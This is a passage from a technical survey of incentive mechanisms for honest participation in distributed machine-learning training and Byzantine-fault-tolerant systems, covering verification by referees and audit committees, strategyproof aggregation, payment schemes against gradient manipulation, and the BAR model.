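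The procedure works only if honest providers get the same result down to the last bit. Ordinary hardware doesn't ensure this, because computers round after each addition and different chips add in different orders. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions.

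Fixing the order prevents the hardware from doing some of the work in parallel. Training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on a larger A100 took 126% longer. Since two providers do the work, training the smaller model on A100s takes about 3.3 times as much computing time as a single ordinary run. That is far less than a cryptographic proof needs, which Arun and colleagues put at no less than 10,000 times the original computation. The library so far covers only training on a single graphics card at 32-bit precision, whereas large models train on many cards, often at lower precision.

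The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If none is, it accepts a wrong result, and two providers who send the same wrong result don't cause a dispute.

### A committee that checks samples

Checking only part of the training takes much less computation than doing all of it twice. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a model pays a single provider to fine-tune it, and a committee audits samples of the work. The owner first publishes the starting model, the data and every random choice the training will involve. The provider saves the training state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps, and puts a fingerprint of all the saved states on a blockchain. A random draw selects the intervals to audit only after the fingerprint is on the blockchain. Each committee member restarts from the saved state at the beginning of a selected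 interval and repeats the training up to its end.

Committee members may use different hardware, and their results don't have to match the provider's exactly. They compare the gradient at the endpoint they reached with the gradient at the endpoint the provider claimed. They reject the interval if the gradients differ by more than a limit based on honest runs on ten kinds of graphics card. The provider is paid only if a majority accepts the sampled work.

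Su and colleagues tested several shortcuts a provider might take to save money, including reusing an old gradient and leaving out a tenth of each batch of data. The check caught all of them in the intervals it examined. When the researchers reused a limit under conditions other than those they had set it for, the check rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals.

In a million-step job with 500 intervals, a 5% audit checks 25 of them. A provider who faked a tenth of the intervals would have about a 93% chance of having at least one fake audited, compared with 5% for a provider who faked only one. Su and colleagues estimate that this audit adds 14.3% to the computing with a five-member committee and requires a deposit of about $493 from the provider. If the committee audited only 1% of the intervals, the deposit would rise to about $2,436, consistent with the inspection condition, which requires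 a larger penalty when there are fewer checks.

Their payment rule extends that condition to honest mistakes and outside motives. Let d be the chance of catching a deviation, e the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, and V whatever the provider gains from a successful deviation apart from saving costs. If faking costs nothing, honest work pays when

(d − e)(R + S) > c + (1 − d)V

With e = 0.5% and the earlier values R = 10, c = 6 and S = 20, a provider who only wants to save money is honest if d exceeds 20.5%. If hiding a backdoor in the model is worth 30 to the provider, d has to exceed about 60%.

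This condition covers the provider, but committee members can also choose whether to do their work. Su and colleagues assume both that participants are rational and that a majority of the committee honestly follows the checking procedure. Their payment conditions require the committee's fee to cover its costs, and the provider's penalty to cover the fee. Neither condition distinguishes a member who repeats the training from one who simply votes to accept. If the deposit keeps the provider honest, the idle member's votes are almost always right. In a committee of five, two idle members do no harm as long as the other three do their work, but three idle members form a majority that accepts whatever the provider sends.

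### Whether the last honest party has a reason to act

Verification reduces the number of parties who have to be honest. A median over 101 workers needs 51 honest ones. OVIG needs three honest committee members but no honest provider, and Verde needs one honest provider. *opML* also needs just one honest party, and gives the example of ten validators who are each malicious with probability one half. The chance that at least one of them is honest is 99.9%, compared with only about 38% for more than half.

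The 99.9% figure rests on the assumption that each validator's honesty is independent of the others'. But if validators are self-interested, each one's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose there is no bounty, checking costs a validator 3, and a round in which nobody checks costs every validator 10 on average, because the submitter may have faked the result. Each validator would like someone else to check, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma.

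In the symmetric equilibrium, each validator checks just often enough to make the others indifferent between checking and not checking. With two validators, each checks 70% of the time, and nobody checks in 9% of rounds. With ten, each checks about 12.5% of the time, and nobody checks in 26% of rounds. When validators choose whether to check, adding more of them therefore makes it less likely that anyone does, although it would make an honest validator more likely to be present if honesty were a matter of chance.

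Verde gives a provider a better reason to work than a vote does, because a provider that trains the model properly can prove a cheating partner wrong. But the provider must also gain something by winning the dispute. Suppose both providers return the model from after the first training step, which costs them almost nothing. RepOps ensures that their results match exactly, and each earns R. A provider that did the full training instead would win the dispute, but if it still earned only R, it would be worse off by c.

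Suppose the winner also receives a bounty b from the loser's deposit. Against an idle partner, training nets R + b − c, which beats the R from faking if b is greater than c. Against a partner who trains, training nets R − c, while faking loses the deposit. With R = 10, c = 6 and a deposit of 20, a bounty of 7 makes training the better choice whatever the partner does. This also requires that neither provider can see the other's hash before sending its own, or it could copy the hash and skip the work.

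The bounty fails if one owner controls both providers, because it then only moves money between the owner's accounts. Idling earns the two accounts 20 in total, while honest training nets 8. Arun and colleagues recognize that their system still needs payments for training and for exposing cheats, and a pool of providers unlikely to collude. Their referee can prove which of two conflicting results is wrong, but only if the providers have a reason to disagree.

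## Workers who care what the model learns

Some workers are willing to compute but want a particular result. A children's hospital wants a model that works well for children, and a company might want its competitors to get a worse model than its own. These workers may get closer to the result they want by sending something other than their true gradients, even though they have no reason to skip the work or ruin the model for everyone.

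Suppose three workers want a parameter to be 0, 0 and 3, and each reports a number to the aggregator. If the aggregator takes the mean and everyone is truthful, the result is 1. The third worker can get exactly what it wants by reporting 9, since (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3. The other two could bring the mean back to 0 by reporting −4.5 each, but the third could then report 18, and so on. If the aggregator takes the median and the other two are truthful, the result is 0 whatever the third worker reports, so the third worker gains nothing by exaggerating.

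A rule is strategyproof if no worker can bring the result closer to the value it wants by reporting a different value. The median of an odd number of reports has this property. If the median is below what a worker wants, any report above the median leaves the median unchanged, and a report below it can only lower it. With an even number of reports, taking the midpoint of the two middle ones is not strategyproof. If two workers want 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and the first worker can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's 1980 solution was in essence to add a fictitious voter.

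The protection applies only if workers are supposed to report what they want. In an earlier example, a worker was able to raise the median from 2.0 to 2.2 because it wanted a higher value than the 1.8 it had computed.

### From one parameter to many

The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof if workers judge each parameter separately, but it may not be if they care about a combination of parameters. Suppose two workers want (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a third wants (1.5, 1.5) but mainly cares that the two parameters add up to 3. If all three are truthful, the result is (1.5, 0), which adds up to 1.5. If the third worker reports (3, 1.5) instead, the result is (3, 0), which adds up to 3. The parameters of a neural network work in combination, so such preferences are likely to be common in training.

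Another way to extend the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. If each worker pulled the result towards its own report with the same force, the pulls would balance at the geometric median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a worker can gain by misreporting under this rule.

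In a version of their first example, one worker wants (0, 0), another wants a point extremely far to the right, and a third wants (0, 2). If everyone is truthful, the result is about (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 away from what the third worker wants. If the third worker reports (0, 3) instead, the result moves to about (0.87, 1.5), which is 1.00 away. The worker can't pull harder, but it can choose the direction of its pull, and pulling straight towards its target isn't always best. With one parameter there are only two directions, and a truthful report always pulls in the right one.

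El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if telling the truth never leaves the result more than 1 + α times as far from a worker's target as the worker could get it by lying. In the example, that ratio is 1.15. They prove that with two or more parameters, the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α. If the other reports fall almost on a line, a worker can easily move the result along the line but can hardly move it sideways. A worker whose target is off to one side may then bring the result much closer to it by misreporting so as to pull more nearly along the line.

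A worker can gain a lot by misreporting only if its target is in a very precise location. If the other reports come independently from a smooth distribution and there are enough of them, the geometric median is α-strategyproof with high probability, for an α that depends on the distribution. But the other workers may be strategic too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which workers shift their reports towards the most disputed direction, which flattens the reports and gives everyone more reason to do the same.

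They also note that no minority can move the geometric median arbitrarily far, so a rule can resist Byzantine workers without being strategyproof.

### Competitors

If the goal is the average of the workers' targets, which is 1 in the first example, the aggregator can't rely on the median. It has to use the mean and give workers some other reason to report truthfully.

Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that want a good model for themselves and a bad one for their rivals. In the simplest version, N firms estimate an unknown mean μ from their own samples. Each sends its sample average to a server, which returns the average of all the messages. If firm i's final estimate is θᵢ, its reward is

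Rᵢ = average of ‖θⱼ − μ‖² over the other firms − λᵢ · ‖θᵢ − μ‖²

The weight λᵢ is how much the firm cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. A firm may add random noise or a constant bias to its message. It may also protect itself by mixing the server's answer with its own average.

Suppose three firms each have a mean squared error of 3 on their own, and sharing truthfully reduces it to 1. If one firm adds noise with a variance of 9, it can subtract that noise from the server's answer, so its own error stays at 1 while its rivals' errors rise to 2. The rivals can reduce this to 1.67 by giving their own averages a third of the weight. More noise would push their errors closer to 3, but the shared estimate would always be of some use to them, so the first firm always gains by adding more.

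Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in which every firm's manipulation is finite. At least one firm always wants to distort its message further, and the others get no benefit from collaborating.

Their first remedy is a payment based on how far each message mᵢ is from the average message m̄:

pᵢ = C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − average of C · ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² over the other firms

The payments sum to zero, so the server neither profits nor loses. Truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium if C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1), a threshold of 1/3 for three firms. In the example, the noise increases the first firm's reward by 1 but increases its expected payment by 3C. When everyone is truthful, expected payments are zero. With at least three firms, each firm does better by taking part than by working alone if λᵢ exceeds N/(N − 1)², or 0.75 for three firms. Other equilibria exist, but Dorner and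 colleagues argue that they are hard to coordinate on and leave the firms worse off in total when every λᵢ is at least 1.

The payments work only if firms value money on the same scale as accuracy. The second remedy needs no money because the server instead adds noise to the estimate it returns to each firm, with variance C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖², so a firm whose message is far from the average gets a less accurate estimate. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium if λᵢ > 1/(N − 1)² and C > 1/(λᵢ(N − 1)² − 1). Honest firms also receive some noise because their samples differ, but with a suitable C their errors still shrink with N as fast as under full cooperation. In worst-case analyses, by contrast, the error caused by a fixed fraction of Byzantine workers doesn't disappear as more workers join.

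For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues limit manipulation to adding noise, not bias, and firms must decide how much to add before training starts. If the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the server can then set the payments to make manipulation arbitrarily small. Dorner and colleagues also report that payments made honesty worthwhile in experiments with handwritten characters and tweets, where the loss was not convex.

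### Clients with different data

Workers can have a reason to manipulate their gradients even if they don't mind how well anyone else does. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example with four clients and one parameter x. Their losses are:

- Client 1: x²
- Client 2: (x − 1)² + 1
- Client 3: 3(x − 2)² + 2
- Client 4: (x − 0.5)² + 3

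Truthful training minimizes the average loss at x = 1.25. If client 1 triples its gradients, it counts as three clients, and the model settles at 0.94. Client 1's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. If every client can do this, they may all end up worse off. In a related game in which many clients estimate means, Chakarov and colleagues find that clients exaggerate on average at equilibrium and that all of them have larger errors as a result.

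In their model, client i sends aᵢ times its true gradient plus noise of size bᵢ, with |aᵢ| ≥ 1. It can also change the gradient's direction to a limited extent, or choose its manipulation in response to earlier rounds. Its payment in each round depends on the length of its message:

pᵢ = Cₜ · (‖mᵢ‖² − average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients)

These payments also add up to zero. Message length is a better sign of cheating here than distance from the average, because exaggeration always makes a message longer, while honest clients with different data can be far apart.

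For smooth, strongly convex losses and N clients, Chakarov and colleagues prove that if all the other clients are truthful, a client's best strategy is within ε of the truth, and lying gains it at most √2 · LGε/N. Here L bounds how quickly the client's reward changes with the model, and G depends on the step sizes and the number of rounds. A smaller ε requires larger payments. If the differences between clients stay within fixed limits, the largest payment shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the model's error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT).

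A truthful client may still have to pay. In the four-client example, once the model has settled at 1.25, client 3 has a gradient of −4.5, much larger in magnitude than the others', so it pays about 17.3C in every further round. The theorems limit such payments but don't guarantee that client 3 would rather pay than leave.

The example also shows why it matters that a client can't shrink its gradients. Suppose the payment coefficients add up to 0.3 over the rounds after the model has settled. The last column of the table is client 1's loss plus what it pays.

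| What client 1 sends | x | Its loss | Its payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true gradient | 1.25 | 1.56 | −0.40 | 1.16 |
| three times its gradient | 0.94 | 0.88 | 5.35 | 6.23 |
| zero | 1.50 | 2.25 | −1.40 | 0.85 |

The payments make tripling its gradient a bad idea for client 1, but it now does best by sending zero, which also lets it skip the computation. With smaller coefficients, it would still prefer sending its true gradient to sending zero. The condition |aᵢ| ≥ 1 rules out sending zero. Without payments, that condition would be reasonable, because a client that shrinks its gradient loses influence, but the payments can more than make up for that loss.

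Chakarov and colleagues tested the payments on handwritten characters, tweets and the works of Shakespeare. Each experiment had three clients, one of which multiplied its gradients by up to three while the others were truthful. Large enough payments made exaggerating unprofitable in all three tasks, though for the tweets it had brought little benefit even without payments. The payments also worked when the server used the coordinate-wise median, where exaggeration had a smaller effect than under the mean.

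### Neighbours who pay each other

*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) considers a network with no server to collect payments. Each agent keeps its own copy of the model. In every round, it averages its copy with those of its neighbours, takes a step using its own gradient and sends the result to those neighbours. An agent may multiply its gradient by any a ≥ 1 and add noise.

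Neighbours don't see one another's gradients, so the payment depends on how abruptly each copy changes course:

Δᵢ = ‖θᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − 2θᵢ,ₜ + θᵢ,ₜ₋₁‖²

The neighbour with the larger Δ pays the other Cₜ times the difference between their Δs. For example, if one agent's parameter goes from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.7, its steps are −0.2 and −0.1. These differ by 0.1, so its Δ is 0.1² = 0.01. If its neighbour's parameter goes from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.3, the steps are −0.2 and −0.5. These differ by 0.3, so the neighbour's Δ is 0.3² = 0.09, and it pays the first agent 0.08Cₜ. Both agents have all the numbers, so each can check the amount.

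Chen and Wang prove that if the other agents are truthful, the manipulation worth making in round t shrinks towards zero as t grows. An agent's total gain from lying therefore stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. They point out that the corresponding limit for Chakarov and colleagues' payments is finite only if the number of rounds is finite. They also prove that for strongly convex losses, every copy converges to the exact optimum, with a squared error that shrinks like 1/Tᵛ for some v between 1/2 and 2/3. For losses that are only convex, the average excess loss also goes to zero, but more slowly.

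A tighter limit on lying again requires larger payments. The payment coefficient in the theorem also has to grow during training, because the steps get smaller and exaggeration becomes harder to detect.

In the experiments, five agents connected in a circle learned to recognize characters or predict the next letter in Shakespeare, and two of them manipulated their gradients. Without payments, exaggerating gradients or adding noise increased the manipulators' utility and reduced test accuracy. With large enough payments, they gained the most utility by being truthful, and the model lost less accuracy. The coefficient in the accuracy tests grew much more slowly than the theorem requires, and Chakarov and colleagues used a constant coefficient, so both sets of results support the general idea more than the exact formulas.

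### Rewards over many rounds

An aggregator that can pay workers but not charge them can still make rewards depend on past behaviour. In *Distributed Learning with Strategic Users* (Akbay and Zhang, 2022), users care about privacy. In each round, a user either cooperates by sending a gradient with some protective noise, which gives up some privacy, or defects by sending random noise. The server pays either a fixed reward or nothing.

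The server can't observe which users cooperated, so it estimates the true gradient from all the reports and counts a report as cooperative if it is closer to that estimate than to zero. The probability that it pays a user depends on this classification and on whether it paid that user last time.

The probabilities come from zero-determinant strategies, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. In a repeated two-player game, such a strategy lets one player impose a linear relation between both players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Akbay and Zhang tested two kinds. An extortioner strategy ties the user's payoff to the server's, so the user gains by cooperating more often. An equalizer strategy fixes the user's payoff, so the user gains nothing by either defecting or cooperating.

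Wrong guesses about who cooperated would weaken the strategy, so the server widens the gap between the rates at which it pays apparent cooperators and apparent defectors. Suppose the strategy calls for paying 80% of cooperators and 50% of defectors among the users paid last time. If the server recognizes 90% of cooperators and mistakes 10% of defectors for cooperators, it should pay 84% of those who seem to cooperate and 46% of those who seem to defect.

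Akbay and Zhang ran experiments with 50 users, and training converged with every type of user they tried. It was slowest with users who cooperate after being rewarded for cooperating or punished for defecting. The server's wrong guesses confused these users, and they cooperated less and less. All the users followed fixed rules, so the experiments don't show whether people trying to maximize their payoffs would choose to cooperate. The guesses also become less reliable as the model approaches its optimum, because the true gradient is then close to zero.

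### Clients who may leave

The server can also try to keep clients by giving them the model they want. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes FedUCA, a method for institutions such as hospitals. Each client tests the shared model on its own data and takes part only if the shared model is more accurate than its local one. Otherwise the client carries on alone and sends no update that round.

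Dropouts can cause more dropouts. The first shared model averages very different local models, so it may not suit any client. Clients then reject it, the server receives fewer updates, and the next model is worse.

FedUCA tries to prevent this by adjusting each client's weight in the average. The server sends each client its current weight, so the client can subtract its own contribution and work out how accurate the model would be at other weights. The client fits a curve to the results and sends the server the curve's three parameters and the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible.

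The server plans with several sets of weights at once, but each client receives their average. Suppose a client's accuracy at weight r is 0.4 + 2.4r − 4r². This is 60% at a weight of either 0.1 or 0.5, but 76% at their average, 0.3. If the server ensures that 60% is acceptable, the client gets a margin of 16 points. Mixing weights this way makes the server's plan more cautious, but it doesn't make any new weights possible, because the server could have chosen 0.3 directly.

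In a test with small photographs in ten classes, FedUCA kept 53% of clients taking part and reached an accuracy of 66.9%, while ordinary averaging kept 11% and reached 16.6%. Forcing everyone to take part for the first five rounds raised the accuracy of ordinary averaging to 47.7%. Across all the image tests, FedUCA's lead over this warm start ranged from 1.2 to 20.2 percentage points. When FedUCA used one set of weights instead of five, participation in the photograph test fell to 29%, but accuracy fell only to 63.8%.

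The choice of weights may not explain most of the improvement. In one variation, FedUCA gave all clients almost equal weights, much as ordinary averaging does, and about 49% of them still took part. Part of the difference may come from how FedUCA's clients judge the model, or from a fallback rule that gives one client an acceptable weight if none would otherwise stay.

Adjusting the weights also biases what the model converges to, as Yashwanth and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that clients report their thresholds truthfully, although a hospital could try to gain influence by demanding more accuracy than it needs. A client's utility depends only on accuracy, so computing costs don't affect whether it stays.

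### One worker who ignores its payoff

Most of these models simplify in the opposite direction from the honest-worker convention, assuming that every worker pursues its own utility and none is Byzantine. Akbay and Zhang state that all their users are "utility-driven". Chen and Wang exclude malicious agents and add that such agents might even receive payments by always using very small gradients.

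The table gives the effect of a single worker who doesn't care about its payoff.

| Method | What holds if all workers are rational | With one worker who ignores its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Median, one parameter, odd number of workers | the truth is best, whatever others report | still holds |
| Dorner and colleagues' payments and noisy estimates | the truth is best if the others are truthful | the mean can end up anywhere, and the truth may no longer be best |
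| Chakarov and colleagues; Chen and Wang | exaggeration gains little, and training converges | payments may still discourage exaggeration, but training may not converge |
| Akbay and Zhang | training converges if defectors send random noise | a report that always points the wrong way can misdirect training |
| FedUCA | the server finds weights that clients accept | a false curve can earn weight for a useless model |

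With the median, a worker still can't gain by lying when another worker is faulty, because this holds whatever the other workers report. If one of the two workers who want 0 breaks down and reports 1,000, the median changes from 0 to 3, but neither of the remaining workers could get a result it prefers by lying.

Under Dorner and colleagues' payments, one saboteur can give honest firms a reason to lie. Suppose three firms all have a true average of 0, but one always reports 9. The mean is 3, the saboteur pays 27C, and the other two receive 13.5C each. If one of them expects this and reports 4.5 instead of 0, it receives 20.25C because its report is closer to the new mean. It also benefits by making its honest competitor's estimate worse. If the server adds noise to the estimates it returns instead of using payments, the honest firms' estimates get noise with a variance of 9C because the saboteur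 has moved the mean away from their reports. The saboteur's estimate gets more noise, but this doesn't hurt a saboteur that doesn't use the estimate.

Yashwanth and colleagues suggest adding robust aggregation to FedUCA to deal with Byzantine clients, but the two are hard to combine. A client can work out its curve only because the shared model is a weighted average from which it can subtract its own part. With a median, the client has no such part to subtract, and the server has no weight to offer it for staying.

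## Models with obedient, rational and arbitrary nodes together

Krum and the median withstand saboteurs but rely on everyone else to follow the protocol. Dorner and colleagues' payments give rational firms a reason to be truthful, but a single saboteur can disrupt the scheme. A project with many owners may have both saboteurs and self-interested participants. In 2005, Aiyer and colleagues proposed the BAR model for services that run on machines with many owners. The model is named after its three classes of node, which are Byzantine, altruistic and rational.

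### Three classes of node

An altruistic node is what earlier sections called an honest worker. Rational and Byzantine nodes are defined as before, except that the designer must know a rational node's utility function. A node that pursues a goal the designer doesn't know about, such as harming the service, therefore counts as Byzantine, even if it pursues that goal rationally.

Aiyer and colleagues set two standards for a protocol. Under the stricter one, the protocol keeps its guarantees despite the Byzantine nodes, and every rational node does best by following it exactly. Under the looser one, rational nodes may deviate, but the guarantees must hold under every deviation that would benefit them. If a worker can compute the same gradient using fewer resources than a training protocol prescribes, the protocol fails the stricter standard but may still meet the looser one.

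To prove the stricter standard, they first show that the protocol works if every non-Byzantine node follows it. Then, for each message, they show that no node gains by leaving it out, changing it, sending it early or late, or adding another. The proof assumes that rational nodes expect as many Byzantine nodes as the model allows, and expect those nodes to do as much harm as they can. It also assumes that a node with nothing to gain by deviating will obey, because changing the software takes some effort.

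### A backup service that makes obedience pay

Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build BAR-B, the shared backup service mentioned earlier, for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory or 30 co-workers. A trusted authority decides who may join and ties each identity to a real person or organization, so a member can't come back under a new name after misbehaving. At most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes may be Byzantine, and all the others can be rational, so the service doesn't need any altruistic nodes.

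Storing and retrieving a file works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the file and splits it into chunks, with enough redundancy to survive the loss of some of them. It sends each chunk to a different member.
2. Each member who stores a chunk returns a signed receipt.
3. When the owner asks for a chunk back, the storer must return it, prove that its 30-day lease has run out, or prove that the owner has since replaced it.
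4. Any other signed answer, together with the receipt, amounts to a confession. The other members then evict the storer, who loses its own backups.

A storer could avoid confessing by not answering. The owner would know that no answer came but couldn't prove it, just as a volunteer in Gorbunov and colleagues' training protocol can't prove that another worker sent it nothing. BAR-B therefore lets the owner send its request through a log that all the members maintain, so everyone can see whether an answer arrives in time.

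Sending everything through the log would be slow, so the owner normally asks the storer directly and enters only a summary of the request in the log. The storer has an incentive to answer because otherwise the full request will go through the log, which will use more of its resources. For a 2 MB file, this shortcut cut storage time by 40% and traffic by a factor of five.

Members also need a reason to maintain the log. They take turns adding entries, so each needs it to work. If a member owes another a message, the other stops communicating with it until the message arrives, and a member whom too many others ignore can't get its own entries approved. A message reporting that someone's entry never arrived is as long as the longest possible entry, so a member can't save bandwidth by pretending to have received nothing. Members who are late have to send extra messages as a penalty.

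One of these incentives requires an additional node. A member whose entry is late wants the group to accept it anyway, while the others want to move on to their own turns. The others therefore finish the round without that member, which takes at least 3f + 2 nodes instead of the usual 3f + 1.

In tests with 11 nodes, storing 100 MB took 219 seconds, retrieving it took 90 seconds, and recovering it after a disk failure took just under six minutes. One round of the log took less than 60 milliseconds with five nodes and 175 milliseconds with 23. An earlier protocol without these incentives took 15 milliseconds on slower hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to digital signatures, which confessions require.

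That speed is adequate for backups, but the tests measured only the overhead of the incentives. Because the nodes were programs, the tests did not show whether students trying to save bandwidth would obey. The argument that real owners would obey depends on the proof and on the assumption that they value a reliable backup far more than the bandwidth it uses.

### Lazy forwarding in the Dolev–Strong protocol

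When Clement, Li and colleagues, in *BAR Primer*, took up the subject, nobody had documented a case of selfish nodes breaking a protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults. They found one in a classic protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. It lets a leader broadcast a value so that all non-faulty nodes accept the same one, even if up to f nodes are faulty. Nobody can forge signatures, and the broadcast takes f + 1 rounds:

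1. In the first round, the leader signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. In each later round, a node that has just received a new value adds its own signature and forwards the value to every node that has not yet signed it. No node forwards more than two values.
3. After the last round, a node that has received exactly one value accepts it. A node that has received none, or more than one, concludes that the leader is faulty.

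Clement and colleagues turn this into a game in which the nodes take turns as leader indefinitely. Every node gains utility when a broadcast succeeds and loses some for each message it sends. If all non-faulty nodes follow the protocol, every broadcast succeeds, but following it is not a Nash equilibrium.

A node can do better by saving messages with the lazy strategy. It makes sure only that f + 1 others have a value, instead of forwarding it to everyone who might need it. At most f of those f + 1 nodes can be faulty, so at least one will pass the value on to everybody else, and the broadcast still succeeds. With ten nodes, f = 2 and no faulty leaders, an obedient node sends 81 messages over ten broadcasts, while a lazy one sends 21.

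This works only if the others are not lazy too. Suppose there are five nodes, of which the leader, A and B are lazy and the other two are faulty.

1. The leader has to reach only three of the other four nodes. It picks A and the two faulty ones.
2. A knows that the leader has the value, so it has to reach only two more. It picks the two faulty nodes.
3. The faulty nodes stay silent, so B receives nothing.

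The leader and A accept the value, while B concludes that the leader is faulty. If lazy nodes pick recipients at random and faulty nodes always stay silent, this happens in one in six broadcasts with a non-faulty leader. Each lazy node relied on another node to finish the forwarding, and all three lose the benefit of the broadcast.

Clement and colleagues prove that obeying is not an equilibrium, but they don't prove that universal laziness is one. Nodes that kept seeing broadcasts fail might start forwarding more. The example therefore doesn't show how selfish nodes would end up behaving, but it removes the reason for expecting them to obey.

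Their repaired protocol, Just TRB, makes omitted messages easy to notice. In every broadcast, each node sends exactly two messages to each of the others, using dummy messages of the same cost if it has nothing to forward. A node that receives fewer than two from a partner permanently stops dealing with that partner. The partner saves the cost of sending messages to that node, but has to send penance messages to its remaining partners whenever that node is the leader, and these cost at least as much as it saved.

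With ten nodes and no faults, each node now sends 180 messages over ten broadcasts, more than twice as many as under the original protocol. Following Just TRB is an equilibrium for nodes that expect faulty nodes to harm them as much as possible, provided the broadcasts are valuable enough to them to justify sending that many messages.

### What players believe about faults

Economists usually assume that all players are rational, so they approached the same problem by adding faults rather than self-interest. Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002) covers implementation, the design of rules under which rational players produce an outcome the designer wants. In his model, up to k players may act in any way, and the rest are rational. Each rational player's strategy must be a best reply to the other rational players' strategies, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do.

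Eliaz showed that if players know one another's preferences, suitable rules exist for a broad class of goals as long as there are at least three players and fewer than n/2 − 1 are faulty. With 11 players, up to four can be faulty. Aiyer and colleagues note that his examples concern auctions among people and that he did not show how to build a computer service this way.

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues extended the idea to coalitions. A set of strategies σ is (k,t)-robust if it meets two conditions for every coalition C of up to k players, every separate set T of up to t arbitrary players, and all strategies φ for C and τ for T. The first condition is that no member i of the coalition gains when it deviates:

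uᵢ(T plays τ, the rest play σ) ≥ uᵢ(T plays τ, C plays φ, the rest play σ)

The second is that the arbitrary players can't harm any player i outside T:

uᵢ(T plays τ, the rest play σ) ≥ uᵢ(everyone plays σ)

Under this definition, players don't need beliefs about faults, because following σ is best in every case. *A Theory of BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues) instead puts beliefs into the utility function. A player considers how many others may be faulty, which ones, and what they might do, then judges each of its strategies either by the worst case or by the probability-weighted average over all cases. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can improve its worst case, or its average, by deviating alone.

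The earlier example of five workers and a median shows how much this choice matters. Computing costs a worker c, a correct output is worth b to it, and the output is correct as long as at least three reports are good. The table gives the fifth worker's gain from computing instead of sending zero when the other four all intend to compute.

| What the fifth worker believes about the other four | Gain from computing | Does it compute? |
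|---|---|---|
| None will fail | −c | no |
| Each fails independently in 5% of rounds | 0.0135b − c | only if c is less than 1.35% of b |
| One may fail, and it assumes the worst | −c | no |
| Two may fail, and it assumes the worst | b − c | yes |

The fifth report matters only if exactly two of the others fail. With a failure rate of 5%, that happens in 1.35% of rounds, so a worker who goes by the average computes only if it is very cheap. A worker who always prepares for two failures computes whenever c is less than b. If all five workers think this way, it is an equilibrium for all of them to compute, and the median gets back the safety margin that the two shirkers had used up. (It is still also an equilibrium for all five to send zero.)

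In this example, computing is not (k,t)-robust for any k ≥ 1. To be robust, it would have to be the best choice in every case, including the one where no node fails and a worker could save c by not computing, without consequences.

Worst-case beliefs make sense for a student whose backup contains the only copy of a thesis, but less so for someone who rents out a graphics card and loses little if one round in a hundred goes wrong. A designer who assumes that workers hold such beliefs gets an equilibrium with a full safety margin only if the workers actually hold them.

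### When robustness is out of reach

Clement and colleagues argue that (k,t)-robustness asks too much of most real systems. They prove that no protocol can achieve it, for k and t of at least one, if three conditions hold:

- Any single node can crash without preventing the desired outcome.
- Sending a message costs something.
- At least one node has to send a message directly to another.

To prove this, suppose the protocol requires A to send B a message. A's strategy has to be best whatever B does, including when B has crashed and reads nothing. In that case, A could skip the message without affecting anyone else and save the resources needed to send it, so A's strategy was not the best one.

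For this to work, A must send the message before it can detect that B has crashed. The first message in any protocol meets this requirement, because no node has received a message yet. So the condition about crashes is easy to satisfy.

The condition about cost is also easy to satisfy, because any cost above zero is enough. If messages are free, the Dolev–Strong protocol is (k,t)-robust, as Clement and colleagues show. Their theorem is therefore less damaging than it may sound. It rules out only protocols under which no node could ever have saved anything, so it still allows a protocol under which a node could have saved at most the cost of a few wasted messages.

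The condition about direct messages matters most for training. Abraham and colleagues' main example, a way of sharing a secret, relies on a mediator who handles all communication and never fails. The aggregator plays a similar role in ordinary distributed training. If it never crashes, no worker wastes a message on a crashed recipient. Only the aggregator could regret a message, because it may send parameters to a worker that has crashed.

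An aggregator can make computing robust against coalitions and faults by inspecting reports at random and paying each worker only for its own report. Suppose it recomputes one report in four, with the reward of 10, cost of 6 and penalty of 20 from the earlier inspection example. A worker then earns 4 by computing and 2.5 on average by faking, whatever the other workers do. A coalition can't improve on this unless its members can copy one another's results, and a faulty worker can't reduce anyone else's pay. But the aggregator must never crash, must be able to repeat a quarter of the work, and must inspect as promised.

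Networks without an aggregator cannot avoid the difficulty this way. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) attributes the difficulty to timing. (k,t)-robustness rules out any deviation that turns out to be beneficial once it is clear who crashed. The BAR model rules out only deviations from which a node expects to gain when it has to decide, and at that point A doesn't know whether B will crash.

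### Consensus without obedient participants

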